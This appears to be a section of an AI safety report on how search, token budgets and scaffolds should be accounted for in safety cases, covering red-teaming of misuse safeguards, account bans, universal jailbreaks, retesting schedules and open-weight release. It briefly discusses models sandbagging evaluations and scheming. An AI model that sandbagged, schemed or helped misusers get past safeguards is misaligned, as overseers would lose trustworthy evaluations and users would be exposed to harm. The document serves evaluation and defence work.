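Under METR's (2024) example protocol, developers adjust the measured score to allow for a period of further elicitation before comparing it with a danger threshold. The protocol also sets a minimum compute budget of twice the cost of a task's human labour, or $800 for an eight-hour task at $50 an hour. AISI's most expensive hacking run with a 50-million-token cap cost less than $60, so on long tasks METR's 2024 rule calls for much more search than AISI's high-budget tests allowed in 2026.

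### "The safeguards will stop it"

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that could help with serious harm. A hypothetical developer offers the model only as a hosted service, with refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on requests and answers, and account bans. The developer also pays for reports of successful attacks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

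A red team is paid to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer plots how many requests each member gets answered against the time spent. It then estimates how much time a misuser would need with the safeguards in place, and compares this with how long such people are likely to keep trying. This gives an estimate of expected harm, which has to stay below a threshold.

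The estimate is cautious only if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Clymer and colleagues require its members to be more competent on average than novice misusers, with competitive resources and good incentives. Search can break this premise because it lets a misuser make more attempts without spending more time. A script can send 10,000 requests while its owner sleeps, but a red team that writes each request by hand would record weeks of work for the same number.

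The case defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. At $40 per million output tokens, for example, that sum would buy up to 750,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, ignoring the cost of input. The red team therefore needs a similar budget for automated attempts.

Account bans can limit how many attempts a misuser makes. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, that the service bans an account after 50 flagged requests, and that a new verified account takes two days to obtain. In two weeks, a misuser would use seven accounts and make 350 attempts, with about a 3% chance of at least one success. Without bans, the misuser could make 10,000 attempts in a night, with a 63% chance. Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. The main red team keeps its accounts but takes a time penalty for each ban, and a second team finds out how long it takes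 to evade the identity checks.

This protection covers only attempts that the service flags and can link to one person. Misusers can also share what they find, so only one of them has to discover a universal jailbreak, a simple method that turns almost any harmful question into one the model will answer. The relevant number of attempts is then the total across everyone searching, which may be far more than any one person could make.

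The developer deals with this by continuing to test after release. The developer claims that it can bring the risk back down within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold, and that its evaluations bound the risk over that month. The month is an arbitrary placeholder, but with this approach the developer has to predict far less future search.

### When a test bounds the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 essay from an AI safety organisation, defines a capability evaluation as one that is meant to produce an upper limit on how dangerous a model could be in a particular deployment. The developer estimates this limit by testing the model with a "bounding adversary", a red team that stands in for the unknown users and is at least as dangerous as them. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists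 who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

Redwood Research compares the red team's labour and skills with the attackers'. For search, the comparison also has to include computation, because 100 contractors with a tight token cap may achieve less than one amateur with a large token budget. The red team also needs scorers and scaffolds at least as good as the attackers'. It should let the model work in its own way, because a limit on calls to the scoring program that seems generous for a person could hold back an agent. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, called the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did.

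In the 2026 ICML talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposed evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute. A developer can then look up the result for each attacker's budget instead of applying one score to all of them. Brown also wants developers' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use, though someone still has to decide which budgets are realistic.

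A curve also shows whether the test can support an inability argument at larger budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound on capability, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

Even a flat curve could mislead if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, because it might score poorly at every budget. Redwood Research thought in 2025 that models could not yet do this selectively, but testers have since reported that models increasingly recognise evaluations. One check is to fine-tune a copy of the model on similar dangerous tasks, so that training penalises underperformance, and see whether its score rises.

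### Projecting beyond the tested budget

Suppose the developer can afford to test up to 50 million tokens but expects some attackers to use 500 million. Take the model in AISI's illustration, which solves 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If success keeps rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, then at t million tokens it is

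5% + 5.4 × log₂(t/2)

Increasing the budget from 50 million to 500 million tokens is another 3.32 doublings, which would add about 18 points and bring success to 48%. If the developer had set a limit of 40%, the model would pass at the tested budget and fail at the projected one.

The projection is sensitive to small errors. If the true rate at 50 million tokens were 25% or 35% instead of 30%, the line would reach about 39% or 56%. AISI warns that its real samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely.

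The line must also flatten before about 400 billion tokens, where it would otherwise pass 100%. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every release period examined, though mostly on tasks much shorter than hacking tasks. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Assumption | Success with 500 million tokens |
|---|---|
| The line continues | 48% |
| Gains stop at 100 million tokens | 35% |
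| Gains stop at 50 million tokens | 30% |
| The attacker has no way to check answers | about 28% |
| Ten separate runs of 50 million tokens, with a perfect scorer | between 30% and 97% |

The fourth row uses a ratio from Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget on that benchmark from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when they did not. Shrinking every gain above 5% in the same proportion gives 28%. In that figure, a run still succeeds if any of its answers is right, so an attacker who has to choose one answer would do worse. The ratio may be quite different for other tasks. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so for hacking the developer should assume a good scorer unless there is evidence against it.

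The last row gives a wide range because ten runs still solve only 30% of tasks if the model solves the same 30% every time, but solve 97% if each run has an independent 30% chance of solving each task. The developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by repeating each task several times. The developer should not treat the 48% from one long run as the most that 500 million tokens can achieve.

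When token prices fall, an attacker can succeed more often on the same budget. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the same $10 pays for a 500-million-token cap, and the straight line gives a success rate of 48%. Each halving of the price adds 5.4 points, so a 10-point margin would disappear once prices had fallen by 72%, even without a better scaffold.

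### The objection to large margins

A developer who adds a generous margin for every possible improvement may withhold models that would have done no harm. In the example, if gains stop at 100 million tokens, the model would reach only 35%, and a developer who relied on the straight-line projection would have blocked it unnecessarily.

METR wrote its example protocol with this problem in mind and wanted to avoid making it overly conservative. The protocol sets cautious thresholds for a fairly cheap first test. When a model crosses one, the developer pauses and builds a better test before adopting costly protections it may not need.

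In this example, a 500-million-token run would average about $100 if cost rises in proportion to the cap. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would then cost about $35,500, which is little to pay to find out whether a release is safe. But METR also sees a danger in changing the test after a model has failed it, because the developer will be under pressure to design a new one that the model passes. It therefore wants independent experts to examine the new test and its results.

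Another version of the objection is that scaffolds add little to a well-trained model. METR found no statistically significant gain from better scaffolding in either its 2024 experiment with GPT-4 or its later comparison with commercial coding agents. Larger token budgets do not always help either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference for two models on hacking tasks.

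These results support a small margin for scaffolding if the developer's scaffold is already good and the tasks resemble those the model was trained on, but dangerous tasks may not resemble them. METR pointed out that its 2024 test set did not focus on dangerous capabilities, and that developers may have optimised less for these, which would leave more easy improvements for others to find.

The results provide less evidence about large budgets. The joint exercise covered only one doubling of the budget, and on Cybench, one of its benchmarks, a model reached the 2.5-million-token limit in only 19% of its failed attempts. In the rest, it stopped for another reason, so a higher limit alone could not have helped, although a scaffold that made it keep trying might have. A developer should set separate margins for better scaffolds and larger budgets, because evidence that one margin can be small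 does not justify reducing the other.

The size of the scaffolding margin is harder to settle. Eli and Joel, in a write-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how fast scaffolding improvements accumulate and concluded that there was too little data. They especially wanted experiments on how well different improvements combine. Two scaffold changes that each add 8 points might add 16 together, or only 8 if they fix the same failures.

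### Expiry dates and triggers

If nobody can forecast improvements well over several years, a developer can limit its claim to a shorter period, as Buhl and colleagues do with the one-year buffer in their sketch. They also want developers to keep checking the safety case's assumptions after release. If the case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual share. A new jailbreak or a significant improvement in methods could trigger an update to the case before the next scheduled one.

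A buffer of "one year of improvement" is useful only if someone can tell when it has run out. The developer could keep a private set of tasks and rerun the same frozen model on them every few months, using the best public scaffold and current prices. If the safety case allowed for a 10-point gain and the score had risen by 8, the buffer would be nearly used up, regardless of how much time had passed.

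Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) found it unclear whether the claim covered only the weights or also the scaffold, memory and tools. The case also did not give the number of copies that would run or explain what would happen if scaffolds changed. Without this information, a reader cannot work out how much search the claim allows for.

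Google DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but did not tie this period to anything measurable. Barrett and colleagues ask for explicit limits based on the model's version, deployment and capabilities. They also want a list of events that would require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or wider access. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make one.

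Short validity periods make outside review difficult. The six reviewers took three months, working about one day a week. A review on that timetable would take up most of a four-month validity period, so the developer would have to involve reviewers before release or pay for a faster review.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the broader criticism that many AI safety cases justify a finished model at release, mainly on the ground that its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with established safety engineering, where a safety case runs from a system's design to its retirement. It also compares these cases with aviation, where the case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on tests.

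A safety case that covers search after release cannot rely on testing alone, because testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion independent tests without a failure. Access limits, monitoring and a plan for stopping the system have to provide much of the remaining assurance.

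### Open weights and hosted services

Those measures are mostly unavailable once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model as often as they like, with any scaffold and any scorer, and the developer cannot see or count the attempts. Users can also undo refusal training by fine-tuning, and they don't have to run the developer's classifiers. The safeguards argument is therefore weak, so the safety case for open release depends mainly on what the model cannot do.

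The inability argument is also harder to make for an open model. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. The safety case may therefore need to anticipate more than one for a hosted model. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a red team to match the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep improving scaffolds and training methods for years. If the model stays on secure servers, the developer can repeat the test as those methods improve and respond to the results.

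The longer the waiting time, the larger the gain a safety case has to allow for. Suppose the cost of a given amount of search halves every year, starting with the model that solves 30% of tasks for $10. A hosted developer who retests every three months and needs a month to respond has to allow for four months of change, which is about 2 points on the straight line. A developer who publishes the weights and expects people to use them for five years has to allow for 27 points, which would raise the success rate to 57%. Both figures leave out better scaffolds, and the five-year figure also leaves out fine-tuning.

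The comparison overstates the extra harm from open release if attackers would have switched to a better model by then anyway. Open models may also help defenders. Clymer and colleagues mention the argument that open-weight models can offset their danger by making society more resilient, but leave it out of their safety case. A developer who relies on this argument needs evidence about defenders, which tests of the model alone cannot provide.

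Hosting provides these advantages only if the developer uses them. A developer that keeps no record of refused requests cannot tell whether someone has sent one or 10,000. Token limits are also hard to set, because the 500 million tokens that might let an attacker break into a network might also let a customer rebuild a large program. If someone steals the weights, the developer can no longer count or stop attempts made with them, so a safety case for a hosted model also depends on the security of its servers.

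### Assumptions to state

A reader can check how a safety case treats search only if the developer states the assumptions behind it. For a hosted model and the risk of hacking, they might look like this:

- Who searches: individuals with no hacking experience and less than $30,000. Criminal groups with paid engineers need a separate argument.
- Budget: up to 500 million tokens per run and $30,000 in total, at the prices on the date of the test. The developer should say which part of this range it measured and which part it projected.
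- Scorer: attackers can tell whether a break-in has worked. In a case about biological weapons, the developer might assume that novices cannot check a design, but would have to defend that assumption.
- Scaffold: the exact version and tools used in the test, with a separate margin for better ones and the evidence for its size.
- Number of attempts: the most that one person could make before a ban, the total expected from all users, and the highest acceptable chance that any of them succeeds.
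- Expiry: a date early enough to leave time for a new test, an outside review and any changes to the service.
- Triggers: a halving of token prices, a public scaffold that uses up half of the margin, a new universal jailbreak, more attempts than the case allowed for, wider access to tools, or any sign that someone has stolen the weights.
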